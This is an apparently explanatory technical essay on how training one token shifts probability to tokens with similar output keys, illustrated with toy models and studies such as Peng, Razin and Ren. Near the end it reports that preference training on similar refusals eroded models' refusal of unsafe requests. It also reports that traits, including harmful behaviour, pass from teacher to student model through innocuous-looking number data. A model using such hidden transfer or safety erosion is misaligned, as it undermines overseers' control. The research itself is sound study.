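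Comparing the same tokens across requests could separate the two explanations. "Q" is in-top-cluster when another capital letter reaches the top ten, and usually out-of-top-cluster when none does. If capital letters in the middle ranks were correct less often when another capital letter was in the top ten, token type couldn't explain the difference, since the tokens would be the same. Some requests are harder than others, so each letter's accuracy would have to be measured against that of other tokens for the same request. Peng and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

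A stronger test would subtract the cluster's average key from each key in it, score the tokens again with the same queries, and check whether more of the middle-ranked tokens were correct. An improvement would be good evidence that the similarity between keys in a cluster does harm, but a decline would be harder to interpret because the subtraction would also remove useful similarities, such as the one between "Mars" and "Venus".

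How common a token is could matter too. Peng and colleagues list the answers that followed from the 50 top-ranked tokens when they asked for infective diseases. Most are diseases, but five are the beginnings of sentences, such as "You're going..." and "We have...", and three were too long to count. Peng and colleagues blame spurious correlation for this nonsense. But words like "You" and "We" begin a great many sentences, and may rank fairly high for that reason alone. (The list also contains "Tuberculosis" twice and "TB" once. The measure counts each of them as a success, so its accuracy figures overstate how many different right answers the model can give.)

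Common tokens rank high in many contexts. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, gave five models, including Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo, sets of 50,000 short extracts from books, websites and Wikipedia. In every set, each model ranked at least one token among its ten most likely for more than 10,000 extracts. For Llama, the most frequent of these "hubs" were the line break, the comma, the full stop, "the" and "and".

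Nielsen and colleagues conclude that this is mostly a sensible way to guess. On one set of texts, Pythia, one of the models, was right 39% of the time when it ranked a hub first and 28% of the time when it ranked another token first. A common word can still be a poor guess for the start of a disease's name. The explanation based on frequency is hard to separate from the one based on keys, since tokens can have similar keys partly because they are equally common.

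Cluster membership is a rough measure of similarity. K-means doesn't guarantee equal cluster sizes, so some clusters may be very large, and a token in one of these is more likely to share it with a top-ranked token even if their keys aren't especially close. The split also treats a near-duplicate of a top-ranked key the same as a key at the far edge of the cluster. Measuring each token's cosine similarity to the nearest top-ranked key would avoid both problems.

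Straight-line distance between keys can also mislead. Nielsen and colleagues found that it makes some tokens near neighbours of many unrelated ones. K-means uses the same distance, but it compares each key with cluster centres rather than with other keys, so this problem may affect it less.

Two tokens in one cluster can also be easier for the model to tell apart than their shared cluster suggests. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied ten models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found that a large share of the difference between a model's two most likely next tokens lay along the directions in which keys vary least across the vocabulary. Changing the query along these directions moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much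 on average.

These directions have little effect on k-means because they contribute little to the distance between keys. K-means could therefore put "cup" and "glass" in one cluster even if the model separates them well after "She poured the milk into the". Such flaws probably make the two groups harder to tell apart, which would hide part of a real effect rather than create a false one. But Xu examined the two most likely tokens in ordinary text, and the result may not hold for tokens ranked 11 to 100.

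### Tests on newer models

Peng and colleagues presented their study as a poster at ICLR in April 2025. No one appears to have published a replication of the study's comparison between tokens inside and outside the top cluster, or a version of it on newer models.

In the closest later work, *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested only part of the claim. They also started answers from tokens at many ranks, completed them greedily and had a language model judge the results. They found valid and invalid tokens mixed together far down the ranking.

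In one example, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B was writing a very short story that began with "In". The token ranked 208th made the misspelling "Ineeded" and led to a story that scored below the threshold for validity, while the token ranked 507th made "Inebriated" and led to a story with full marks. A token ranked 35,007th, "Darth", also led to a story with full marks. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking valid tokens above invalid ones.

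These results don't depend much on greedy decoding, since ten sampled completions per token gave nearly the same curves. The judge is less reliable than the one in the probing test, perhaps because a story is harder to judge than the name of a disease. It agreed with human labels on about 81% of 100 texts. Wrong tokens often outrank right ones in these results, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues didn't examine the keys, so we can't tell from this test whether similar keys are the reason.

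However, when they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model in the main probing test, to name a US state at random, it ranked every valid token above every invalid one. The standard was more lenient here, because a token counted as valid if it could begin a state's name, regardless of what the model would write next. There are also only 50 states, and lists of them are common in training data. Models may rank tokens well when the right answers form a short, familiar list, and less well for open-ended categories such as scientists.

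In mathematics, the rank of the first token has little effect on accuracy. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct start its solutions to school-level problems with tokens of different ranks. It solved 87.69% of the problems when it started with its top-ranked token and 85.41% with its 20th-ranked token, although the top-ranked token was about 50,000 times as probable on average. Most of these tokens were openers such as "First" or "Let", which don't determine the answer. A wrong neighbour does more harm when the first token is already part of a name.

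## What one training step on a correct token does to the other tokens

### How the query moves

Fine-tuning seems to change queries far more than keys, so the simplest way to see its effect is to hold the keys fixed and let only the query move. Suppose a training text continues with token y. The natural logarithm of the probability of any token v is

ln p_v = w_v · h − ln Σ_u exp(w_u · h)

A small change Δh in the query changes the first term by w_v · Δh and the second by about m · Δh, where m = Σ_u p_u w_u is the average of all the keys in the vocabulary, weighted by each token's current probability. The log-probability of v therefore changes by about (w_v − m) · Δh.

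The loss is −ln p_y, so gradient descent moves the query in the direction that raises ln p_y fastest, with η again as the step size:

Δh = η (w_y − m)

Combining the two gives the effect on any token v:

Δ ln p_v ≈ η (w_v − m) · (w_y − m)

The first bracket is v's key minus the mean key, and the second is the trained token's key minus the mean key. v gains if these two differences point in broadly the same direction and loses if they point in opposite directions. Whether v is true matters only to the extent that earlier training has already built it into the query and the keys.

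To a first approximation, the trained token's log-probability can't fall, because it changes by η times the squared length of w_y − m. The changes across all tokens average to zero when weighted by probability, so if the trained token's log-probability rises, at least one other token's must fall.

A token whose key is close to y's does not always gain, because the formula uses each key's position relative to the mean. If nearly all the likely tokens are capital letters, the mean key lies inside their cluster, and "Q" may be on the opposite side of the mean from "P". Neighbours gain most when much of the probability is on tokens with quite different keys.

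The approximation affects only the second term of ln p_v, which is the same for every token, so the error is the same for every token too. The approximation always overstates a gain. The error cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so ln(p_u / p_v) changes by exactly η (w_u − w_v) · (w_y − m).

Real training adjusts the weights of the layers that compute the query, not the query itself. Treating queries as directly trainable is a common simplification, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses to analyse preference training, where the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. When both answers are single tokens, the change in any third token's log-probability depends on the dot product of its key with w_preferred − w_rejected. This is much the same formula as before, with the rejected token's key in place of the mean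 key. Here, though, the preferred token itself can become less likely.

### Training the toy model on "Panda"

In the toy model, the keys are (2, 0) for "P", (1.6, 0.2) for "Q" and (0, 2) for "Sk", and the query starts at (1, 0.6). The mean key is (1.46, 0.48). A training step on "P" with η = 0.5 moves the query by half of (2, 0) − (1.46, 0.48), which takes it to (1.27, 0.36). Repeating the step, with a new mean key each time, gives these probabilities:

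| Steps on "P" | P (correct) | Q (wrong) | Sk (correct) | Q divided by Sk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.453 | 0.343 | 0.204 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.553 | 0.357 | 0.090 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.351 | 0.054 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 0.705 | 0.288 | 0.007 | 44 |

For the first step, the formula predicts changes in log-probability of 0.26 for "P", 0.11 for "Q" and −0.76 for "Sk". The actual changes are 0.20, 0.04 and −0.82, each about 0.06 lower than predicted.

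One training step on a correct token makes the wrong token more likely and cuts the other correct token's probability by more than half. The combined probability of the two correct tokens falls from 66% to 64% and takes three steps to return to 66%.

"Q" starts to lose probability at the second step because the mean key has moved. "P" and "Q" now share 91% of the probability, so the mean key is (1.68, 0.25), very close to the key of "Q" and slightly beyond it in the direction of "P". At first, the probability "P" gained could come from "Sk", but "Sk" now has almost none left, so it has to come from "Q".

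If training on "P" continues, the probability of the wrong neighbour, "Q", tends to zero, so a gain measured after one step doesn't show that a fully trained model would still favour it. But "Q" takes nearly 90 steps to fall below 10%, whereas "Sk", the other correct answer, is below 10% after one. The lead of "Q" over "Sk" grows at every step, so longer training never corrects their ranking.

Fine-tuning usually passes over each example only a few times, in much smaller steps than these, so training of a real model could stop while the neighbour is still gaining or after it has begun to lose. Peng and colleagues observed neighbours gaining when they fine-tuned Llama 3 on correct tokens.

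### Training on several correct answers

The formula is symmetric in v and y, so a step on "Sk" would lower the log-probability of "P" by 0.76, the same amount by which a step on "P" lowers that of "Sk". When a model is trained in turn on two correct answers whose keys lie on opposite sides of the mean, each step therefore undoes part of the one before.

If the training data contain both answers, their steps combine. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) gives the general formula for one step when the target is a probability distribution instead of a single correct answer. If the keys are fixed, the query moves by η times the difference between the average key under the target distribution and the model's mean key m.

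Suppose the target is 50% "P" and 50% "Sk", so the average target key is (1, 1). One step from the original query, again with η = 0.5, gives probabilities of 32.6% for "P", 28.4% for "Q" and 39.0% for "Sk". The combined probability of the correct tokens rises from 66% to 72%, and the probability of the wrong token, "Q", falls from 34% to 28% in this first step.

The probability of "P" also falls, from 45% to 33%, although its target is 50%. The model starts with 80% of its probability on "P" and "Q" together. Because their keys are similar, a query that moves away from "Q" also moves away from "P", so a training step can lower the probability of a right answer along with that of a wrong one.

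Many correct answers in the data would help most if their keys pointed in different directions. If "Panda" and "Polar bear" both begin with the token "P", training on both adds little variety in key directions.

### Training the keys as well

Ordinary training also changes the keys. According to the update formula from Lazić and colleagues, this change lowers the logit of each wrong token v at the trained prompt by η p_v times the squared length of the query. The logits of the most likely wrong tokens fall the most, including those of any close neighbours of the correct token.

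In the toy model, the result reverses if the first step changes both the query and the keys with η = 0.5. The probabilities become 0.701 for "P", 0.234 for "Q" and 0.065 for "Sk". "Q" loses a third of its probability instead of gaining, and "Sk" still loses more.

Whether a wrong neighbour gains in a real model depends on how much of the learning happens in the keys. Peng and colleagues found that the keys in Llama 3 are stable, which suggests that little of it does, but keys move in the direction of the query, where even small movements matter.

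Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, found that the output layer changed faster than any other part of a model during reinforcement learning. This can be consistent with stable keys because Tomihari measured each part's progress as a fraction of its own total change. A layer that hardly moved could therefore still have been the first to finish moving.

Preference training lacks this protection against neighbours. Razin and colleagues also treat the keys as trainable, but the preference loss updates only the keys of the preferred and rejected tokens. For a given prompt, updating those two keys changes every other token's log-probability by the same amount, so which of the other tokens gains most still depends on how well its key aligns with the difference between the two trained keys.

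### From one prompt to another

A training step on one prompt also changes the model's answers to others, because the same layers compute every query. Let x be the prompt in the training text and x′ a second prompt, with its own mean key m′. With the keys fixed,

Δ ln p_v(x′) ≈ η (w_v − m′) · K(x′, x) (w_y − m)

K(x′, x) is a square matrix that describes how similarly the two prompts' queries depend on the network's weights. To calculate it, one works out how a small change to each weight would move each query, multiplies the corresponding movements, and adds up the products. If the queries depend on different weights, K is close to zero and training on x hardly affects x′. If they depend on the same weights in the same way, training on x moves the query for x′ much as it moves the query for x.

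The table also applies when x and x′ are the same prompt. In that case, it corrects the basic formula, which treats the query as directly trainable. Real layers can move the query more easily in some directions than in others, so a wrong neighbour can gain more or less than the basic formula predicts. The trained token still can't lose in a sufficiently small step.

Suppose a training step teaches a model to answer a request for black and white animals with "P", for "Panda". The step will probably also make "P" and "Q", for "Quokka", more likely when the request is for orange animals, though neither pandas nor quokkas are orange. "P" gains because the model treats the two requests similarly, and "Q" gains with it because the two tokens have similar keys.

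*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses a more general version of this formula to study how fine-tuning on one example affects others. The paper suggests that this effect may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned from the answer to another.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes their formula as a product of three factors:

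- the error on the trained prompt, which for each token is the model's probability minus 1 if the token came next, or minus 0 if it didn't;
- the similarity between the prompts, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel;
- an adjustment that subtracts the average change, so that the probabilities at the second prompt still sum to one.

These reduce to the formula above when the keys are fixed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies them only to the first token of a response, because a longer answer adds a separate contribution for each token.

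Tomihari splits the similarity into two parts. One is the K above, which comes from training the layers that compute the query. The other comes from training the keys and adds η (y_v − p_v) h · h′ to the logit of v at the second prompt, where h and h′ are the queries for the two prompts and, as before, y_v is 1 for the trained token and 0 for every other.

If the two queries have a positive dot product, this second part always raises the trained token most at the second prompt, whatever that prompt is. Dot products between queries are usually positive. Tomihari measured queries from different examples and found an average cosine of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, with minimums of 0.25 and 0.04. For Llama 3 8B, Razin and colleagues found positive dot products between the queries for preferred and rejected answers more than 99% of the time. Training the keys therefore holds back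 wrong neighbours on the trained prompt but raises the trained token on almost every other prompt.

The similarity between prompts seems to change slowly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found it relatively stable throughout training in a network that recognises handwritten digits. For language models, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a weaker finding by Ren and Sutherland, that the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. The effect of training can still change. In the toy model, "Q" goes from gaining to losing because the mean key moves, even though the keys never change and the network plays no part.

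The similarity between two facts inside a network need not match their logical relationship. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) edited facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, for instance changing Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian. They compared facts by the cosine between their gradients, which are the directions to move the model's weights to make each answer more likely. The higher the cosine, the better the edit carried over to related facts that should change with it, with a correlation of up to 0.85.

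But the cosine was also very high between a statement and its negation, and after the edit both models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The evidence supports the formula only in part, because Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation among facts that should have stayed the same, where the formula should also apply. This is possibly because they used editing methods that rewrite selected layers, unlike an ordinary training step.

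### What the output layer removes from the gradient

The same derivation also explains a measurement by Godey and Artzi. Training begins with an error for every token, p_v − y_v, a list as long as the vocabulary. It is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. To pass this gradient back to the query, the output layer multiplies each error by the token's key and adds up the results:

Σ_v (p_v − y_v) w_v = m − w_y

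This is the step in the derivation with its sign reversed. In Llama 3 8B, it converts 128,000 errors into 4,096 numbers, so many different patterns of error move the query in the same way.

The toy model goes from three numbers to two. Its table compares the change in logits that would lower the loss fastest with the closest change that a movement of the query can produce:

| Token | Fastest way to lower the loss | Closest change the query can produce |
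|---|---|---|
| P | +0.547 | +0.178 |
| Q | −0.343 | +0.118 |
| Sk | −0.204 | −0.250 |

The error alone would lower "Q", but with these keys, no change to the query can raise "P" and lower both other tokens in those proportions. The resulting change to the query raises "Q" instead.

The part that doesn't get through has 87% of the length of the original gradient, and the part that does has 49%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two parts are at right angles, so the squares of their lengths add up to the square of the original length.

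Godey and Artzi measured the lost part of the gradient in trained models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. On 10,000 web documents, the lost part was 95% to 99% as long as the full gradient. The surviving part had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to 0.3 with the full gradient, and models with larger query dimensions preserved more of the gradient.

By the same rule of squares, a loss of 95% leaves 31% of the gradient's length, and a loss of 99% leaves 14%, so more survives than the 1% to 5% that Murugan (2026) reports in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* Much of the loss comes from the reduction in dimensions. A random choice of 4,096 directions out of 128,000 would preserve about 18% of the length of a typical gradient, which is roughly what the keys preserve.

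The keys could in principle capture more of the gradient. Godey and Artzi found that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions captured 70% of the gradient in Pythia-1B, but the keys don't lie along those directions.

The output layer also changes which tokens the gradient acts on. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gradient still pushed the trained token up, but its largest 5 to 10 entries shrank sharply. A larger share of the remaining gradient went to tokens to which the model gave low probability, in a pattern that Godey and Artzi describe as noise.

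They give a token-by-token example from GPT-2 models and the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." Each of these words was, in turn, the token to learn:

| Token to learn | Some other tokens that the surviving gradient raises |
|---|---|
| Wayne | Rooney, Bruce, Robin, Arkham, Detroit, Michigan |
| May | Other months, Might, Must, Shall, Mayhem, Maya |
| 1907 | Nearby years, metry, amon, Continued |

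The token to learn always received the strongest push, but different spellings of "Wayne" received almost as much. "Wayne" can also refer to the footballer Wayne Rooney, to Bruce Wayne (Batman) or to a place near Detroit, none of which is related to a sentence about John Wayne. "Might" and "Must" were also pushed, although they resemble the verb "may" rather than the month. The derivation predicts this kind of spread, because a word has only one key for all its meanings.

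The nearby years are the most worrying for factual accuracy, because training the model on "1907" also pushes it toward other years, all of which are wrong for Wayne's birth. But the example shows only the direction of one training signal, not what the model would answer after training. "1907" gets the largest push, and later steps can separate it from its neighbours, as happens to "P" and "Q" in the toy model.

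Losing a large part of the gradient isn't evidence that a model has false beliefs. Even the full gradient doesn't reliably move a model toward the truth, since in the toy model it pushes down "Sk" along with "Q". Whether the loss does harm depends on which part of the gradient is missing, and we can't tell that from the length of the missing part. Godey and Artzi measured the loss on general web text and did not test whether models that lose more of the gradient make more false statements.

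The part that misses the query still trains the keys, as Murugan points out. In a very small model, removing this part from the key updates raised the validation loss (the average loss on text held back from training) from 2.26 to 2.89.

It is also unclear how much the loss of gradient slows learning. Godey and Artzi trained models with 2 billion parameters that were identical except for a limit on the number of dimensions the output layer could use. The model with 4,096 dimensions needed 700 million tokens to match the performance that the model with 32 dimensions reached after 11 billion. But fewer dimensions also restrict the scores a model can give, as the softmax bottleneck implies, so the loss of gradient may not be the cause of the difference.

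Murugan separated the two effects in a model with 2.26 million parameters. Halving the number of dimensions only in the gradient sent back to the query raised the validation loss by 0.06, while halving it in the output layer itself raised the loss by 0.18. Most of the increase in loss in this model therefore came from restricting the scores, though a model about a thousand times larger could behave differently.

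## Experiments in which training one token moved its neighbours

### Training Llama 3 on its own correct answers

If the derivation is right, fine-tuning a model on a correct token should also raise the scores of tokens with similar keys. To test this, Peng and colleagues reused the 60 requests from their probing test. For each request, they fine-tuned the model on the correct tokens among its ten most likely first tokens, with a learning rate (step size) of 10⁻⁶.

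For each training step, they measured the change in total probability for tokens in the same key-space cluster as the trained token and for the correct tokens. Both groups included only tokens that ranked in the top 100 before fine-tuning. On average, the same-cluster total rose by 0.98 percentage points and the correct total fell by 0.99.

Individual cases varied far more than this. The plotted changes run from about −15 to +15 points, and the height of the curves suggests a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points. If so, the same-cluster group lost probability in about a third of the cases. With up to 600 cases (ten tokens for each of 60 requests), the averages are probably not due to chance, but they don't reliably predict the effect of any one training step.

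### Does the count include the trained token?

The paper doesn't say whether either total includes the trained token. To see why this matters, suppose a training step raises one token's probability from 10% to 12% and lowers every other token's in proportion, with no spread to any of them. Suppose also that the trained token's neighbours start with 5% of the probability and the other correct tokens with 50%.

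| Totals that include the trained token | Change in same-cluster total | Change in correct total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.11 | −1.11 |
| Same-cluster total only | +1.89 | −1.11 |
| Both | +1.89 | +0.89 |
| Measured by Peng and colleagues | +0.98 | −0.99 |

If only the same-cluster total includes the trained token, a model with no spread would produce a gain and a loss similar to those measured. If neither total includes it, the neighbours did gain. If both include it, the other correct tokens lost more than the trained token gained, as happened to "Sk" in the toy model, but the neighbours may not have gained.

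Peng and colleagues probably left the trained token out of both totals, because they ask whether training generalises to "other" correct tokens or to "other" tokens in the same cluster. The figure's legend also calls the first group "in-top-cluster", their earlier term for certain tokens ranked 11 to 100. If they used that definition here too, it excludes the trained token, which always comes from the top ten. But the group would then contain neighbours of any top-ten token, some of them unrelated to the trained one.

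Tokens with similar keys therefore most likely gained probability. The loss among correct tokens is much weaker evidence. In the example above, they lose 1.11 points only because they started with half of the probability and the trained token's gain had to reduce the total probability of the other tokens.

The same-cluster group contains correct tokens as well as wrong ones, so even a real gain in the group doesn't show that the wrong tokens gained. In the probing test, nearly two thirds of in-top-cluster tokens were correct. If correct neighbours gained 1.5 points while wrong ones lost 0.52, the group's total would still rise by 0.98. Peng and colleagues infer that the effects of fine-tuning may spread to hallucinations, but they did not measure the wrong neighbours separately.

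### A test with four groups

One could settle this by sorting all tokens except the trained one into four groups, by cluster and correctness. The table gives each group's expected change relative to the average of all four.

| Group | If only key similarity matters | If only correctness matters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, same cluster | Up | Up |
| Wrong, same cluster | Up | Down |
| Correct, other cluster | Down | Up |
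| Wrong, other cluster | Down | Down |

The two explanations predict different results for the middle two rows, which the published totals don't separate. Both could be partly right, in which case the size of each effect would be the interesting result.

Averaging the changes in log-probability would be better than adding up probabilities. Subtracting one group's average from another's then cancels the part of the change that all tokens share, so the difference can't come from the requirement that probabilities sum to one.

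The groups should also start with similar probabilities. Training the keys pushes each wrong token down in proportion to its probability, so a group of more likely tokens would fall further for that reason alone. Even with similar starting probabilities, the groups might differ in the kinds of tokens they contain, with more single letters in one and more whole words in another.

Comparing each token with itself would remove both problems. The experiment would train one fresh copy of the model on "P" and another on "Sk", then compare how the probability of "Q" changes in each. "Q" starts with the same probability in both copies, but it shares a cluster only with "P". In the toy model, one step on "P" raises "Q" from 34% to 36%, while one step on "Sk" lowers it to 11%. The two trained tokens should start with similar probabilities, since an unlikely token produces a larger training step.

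The experiment would have to follow the tokens over many steps, because an early gain can reverse, as it does for "Q" in the toy model. Sampling complete answers at the end would show whether the model had become more likely to write "Quokka".

### Similar answers rise, then fall

Ren and Sutherland did follow the effects over many steps, but for whole answers rather than single tokens. They took 5,000 prompts each from Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, two conversation datasets that pair every prompt with a preferred and a less preferred answer. They then fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two small Qwen1.5 models, on the preferred answers.

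Every 25 updates, or 100 training examples, they measured how likely the model found various responses to 500 of the training prompts.

| Response | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| The answer used for training | Rises throughout |
| ChatGPT's rephrasings of that answer | Rise slightly, then fall |
| The less preferred answer to the same prompt | Rises slightly, then falls |
| An unrelated English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
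| The trained answer with its words in random order | Falls from the start |
| An answer to a different training prompt | Rises throughout, but more slowly |

They explain the rise and fall by two opposing pressures. Learning one answer puts upward pressure on the probabilities of responses that the network processes similarly. It also puts downward pressure on every response except that answer, because probabilities sum to one. As the model fits the training answer, the error shrinks and the upward pressure weakens, until the downward pressure is stronger. "Q" also rises and then falls in the toy model.

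This supports the idea that training spreads to similar outputs and that the gain can be temporary. It isn't specific evidence about keys, because similar responses can also produce similar queries. The rise of the unrelated sentence suggests that the models were partly learning to write ordinary English, which would raise many answers at once.

Ren and Sutherland also found that training on one response written by ChatGPT raised the probability of other ChatGPT responses, regardless of their content. They suggest that the model learns phrases that ChatGPT uses often.

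From the last row of the table, they suggest that fine-tuning may make a model answer one question with facts from another. But the model had also been trained on that other answer, paired with its own prompt, so the answer's rise in probability isn't an example of training raising an untrained neighbour. The rise also doesn't show that the model would give the wrong answer, because the average log-probabilities in these experiments were mostly between −100 and −180, and a log-probability of −150 is a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵. Finding out whether the mix-ups occur would require sampling answers and checking their facts.

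A similar experiment on computer code found no such rise among the alternatives. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned models on 2,500 programming examples and tested them on 500 of those examples every 100 updates. The preferred answers became more likely and the other answers less likely, which the paper attributes to probabilities summing to one. But that rule only requires the total probability of the other answers to fall, so it can't explain why each kind fell. Checking every 100 updates might also have missed a short rise at the start.

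### Training a model away from an answer

Unlike fine-tuning on correct answers alone, preference training also gives a model examples of what not to write. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of it, widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers.

Pushing down the rejected answer can move probability to an answer that appears in neither role. If the logits can change independently, a step that pushes down token y changes them by

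Δz_y = −η (1 − p_y)

Δz_v = η p_v for every other token v

When a training step pushes one token down, the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest boost. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. One step with η = 1 that pushes down the third token changes these to about 96%, 4% and 0.2%. The second token loses more than half its probability, even though it wasn't in the training example.

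Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. When they used DPO after ordinary fine-tuning, every kind of response they tracked became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most probable token at each position in the preferred answers. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. In ordinary fine-tuning, the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves had risen only from −130 to −90.

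The squeezing effect can make an unintended answer more likely during preference training even when the keys aren't similar, so such an increase isn't necessarily evidence of spread through key space. A better test is one in which squeezing and key similarity would produce different results.

### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Razin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on likelihood displacement, in which preference training widens the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers but makes the preferred one less likely. Earlier researchers had attributed this to long answers, large datasets or models with too little capacity. Razin and colleagues removed the first two causes by training on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers.

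Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
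|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | "yes", other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No"; "Yes", "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | "yes", other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes", other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

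When the two answers were opposites, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred answer, such as "yes" with a space in front, which is harmless to a reader. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning, so a model trained to prefer "No" over "Never" could end up answering "Yes".

Squeezing alone doesn't explain this. The preferred token was, on average, by far the most probable at the start, so squeezing should have made it even more probable.

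Keys can explain it. With the keys fixed, DPO moves the query in the direction w_preferred − w_rejected. Suppose that the first coordinate of each key stands for negation and the second for how well the token works as a short reply:

- "No" has the key (1, 1).
- "Never" has the key (1, 0).
- "Yes" has the key (−1, 1.5).

The keys for "No" and "Never" have the same amount of negation, so the difference between them is (0, 1), and the training moves the query only toward short replies. A step of size η raises the logit of "No" by η and that of "Yes" by 1.5η. If the model starts with 85% on "No", 14% on "Yes" and 1% on "Never", the probability-weighted average logit rises by 1.06η. The log-probability of "No" therefore falls by 0.06η and that of "Yes" rises by 0.44η, even though the training widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended.

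In the real models, Razin and colleagues found that the difference between the two keys was often largely orthogonal to the preferred token's key. Probability can then move to tokens that have little in common with the preferred answer.

This is better evidence than the same-cluster experiment that training one token can move others through the geometry of the keys, because using one prompt and one token per answer leaves few other possible causes, and the unintended tokens are clearly identified. But it concerns preference training, where the rejected token's key helps set the direction of the update. A fine-tuning step on "No" alone would not subtract the key of "Never" and, to a first approximation, could not lower "No".

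The statements in the prompts came from a dataset about a model's personality and opinions, so a switch from "No" to "Yes" wasn't a factual error. Razin and colleagues did not test factual questions, where the same switch would be an error.

### Longer answers and refusals

For answers of more than one token, the queries matter as well as the keys. A training step at one position in an answer changes the scores at other positions, and the effect is larger where the queries are similar. Razin and colleagues use this to calculate a similarity score for each pair of answers:

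CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

H⁺ is the sum of the model's queries at all positions in the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. CHES stands for "centered hidden embedding similarity". The higher the score, the more probability the preferred answer should lose.

They tested this by training OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B separately on each of five sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, with scores ranging from the lowest to the highest in the collection. In every model, the higher a set's scores, the more the preferred answers' log-probability fell. Two simpler measures of similarity didn't predict the falls. One counted the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and the other took the dot product of the queries at the ends of the two answers.

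The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two models generate pairs of answers to unsafe requests and trained each model with DPO to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were already refusals, so the models were learning to prefer one refusal to another. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. As with "No" and "Never", training on two similar answers made an opposite one more likely.

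Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores no longer lowered the refusal rate. This supports the idea that similar pairs cause the damage. A further experiment also supports it, since refusal rates dropped both when training used only pairs of two refusals and when it used only pairs of two compliant answers.

The refusal experiment measured what the models wrote, not just token probabilities, so the spread can be large enough to change behaviour. The result supports spread through similar representations in general, not only through similar keys, because CHES is computed only from queries. The experiment tested which requests a model will answer, not whether its answers are true.

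### Owls and numbers

Traits can also spread when one model trains on another's output. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a "student" model on number sequences written by a "teacher" model that preferred owls. The student also came to prefer owls, though owls never appeared in the data. Harmful behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

One explanation, known as token entanglement, is very close to the idea of spurious correlations between keys. It has three steps:

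1. An instruction to love owls makes "owl" more likely in the teacher, along with certain numbers linked to it, such as 087.
2. These numbers therefore appear more often in the teacher's output.
3. Training on them raises "owl" in the student.

If the link came from the keys, training either token would affect the other, because the formula for a training step is symmetric in the trained token and the token it affects.

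The researchers who proposed this tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they told the model that it loved the number 087 and asked for its favourite animal, "owl" went from a probability of 1% to being one of the five most likely answers. Telling it that it loved 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while fine-tuning on numbers had worked for 7. The linked numbers also appeared unusually often in the training data for the matching animal. When the researchers prevented the teacher model from sampling its least likely tokens, the transfer's success rate fell from 60% to about 28%.

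These results show a link between numbers and animals, but they don't show that the link is in the keys. A number in the prompt changes the query, so it could affect the answer even if its key is very different from the key for "owl". The tests didn't compare the two keys. According to the proposal, they should be similar because the model has more tokens than dimensions, but a shortage of dimensions doesn't by itself force keys to be similar.

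In the original owl experiments, shuffling the numbers within each response greatly reduced the transfer, although each number appeared as often as before. This is evidence against a simple version of the explanation, in which the student learns about owls just from seeing 087 more often.

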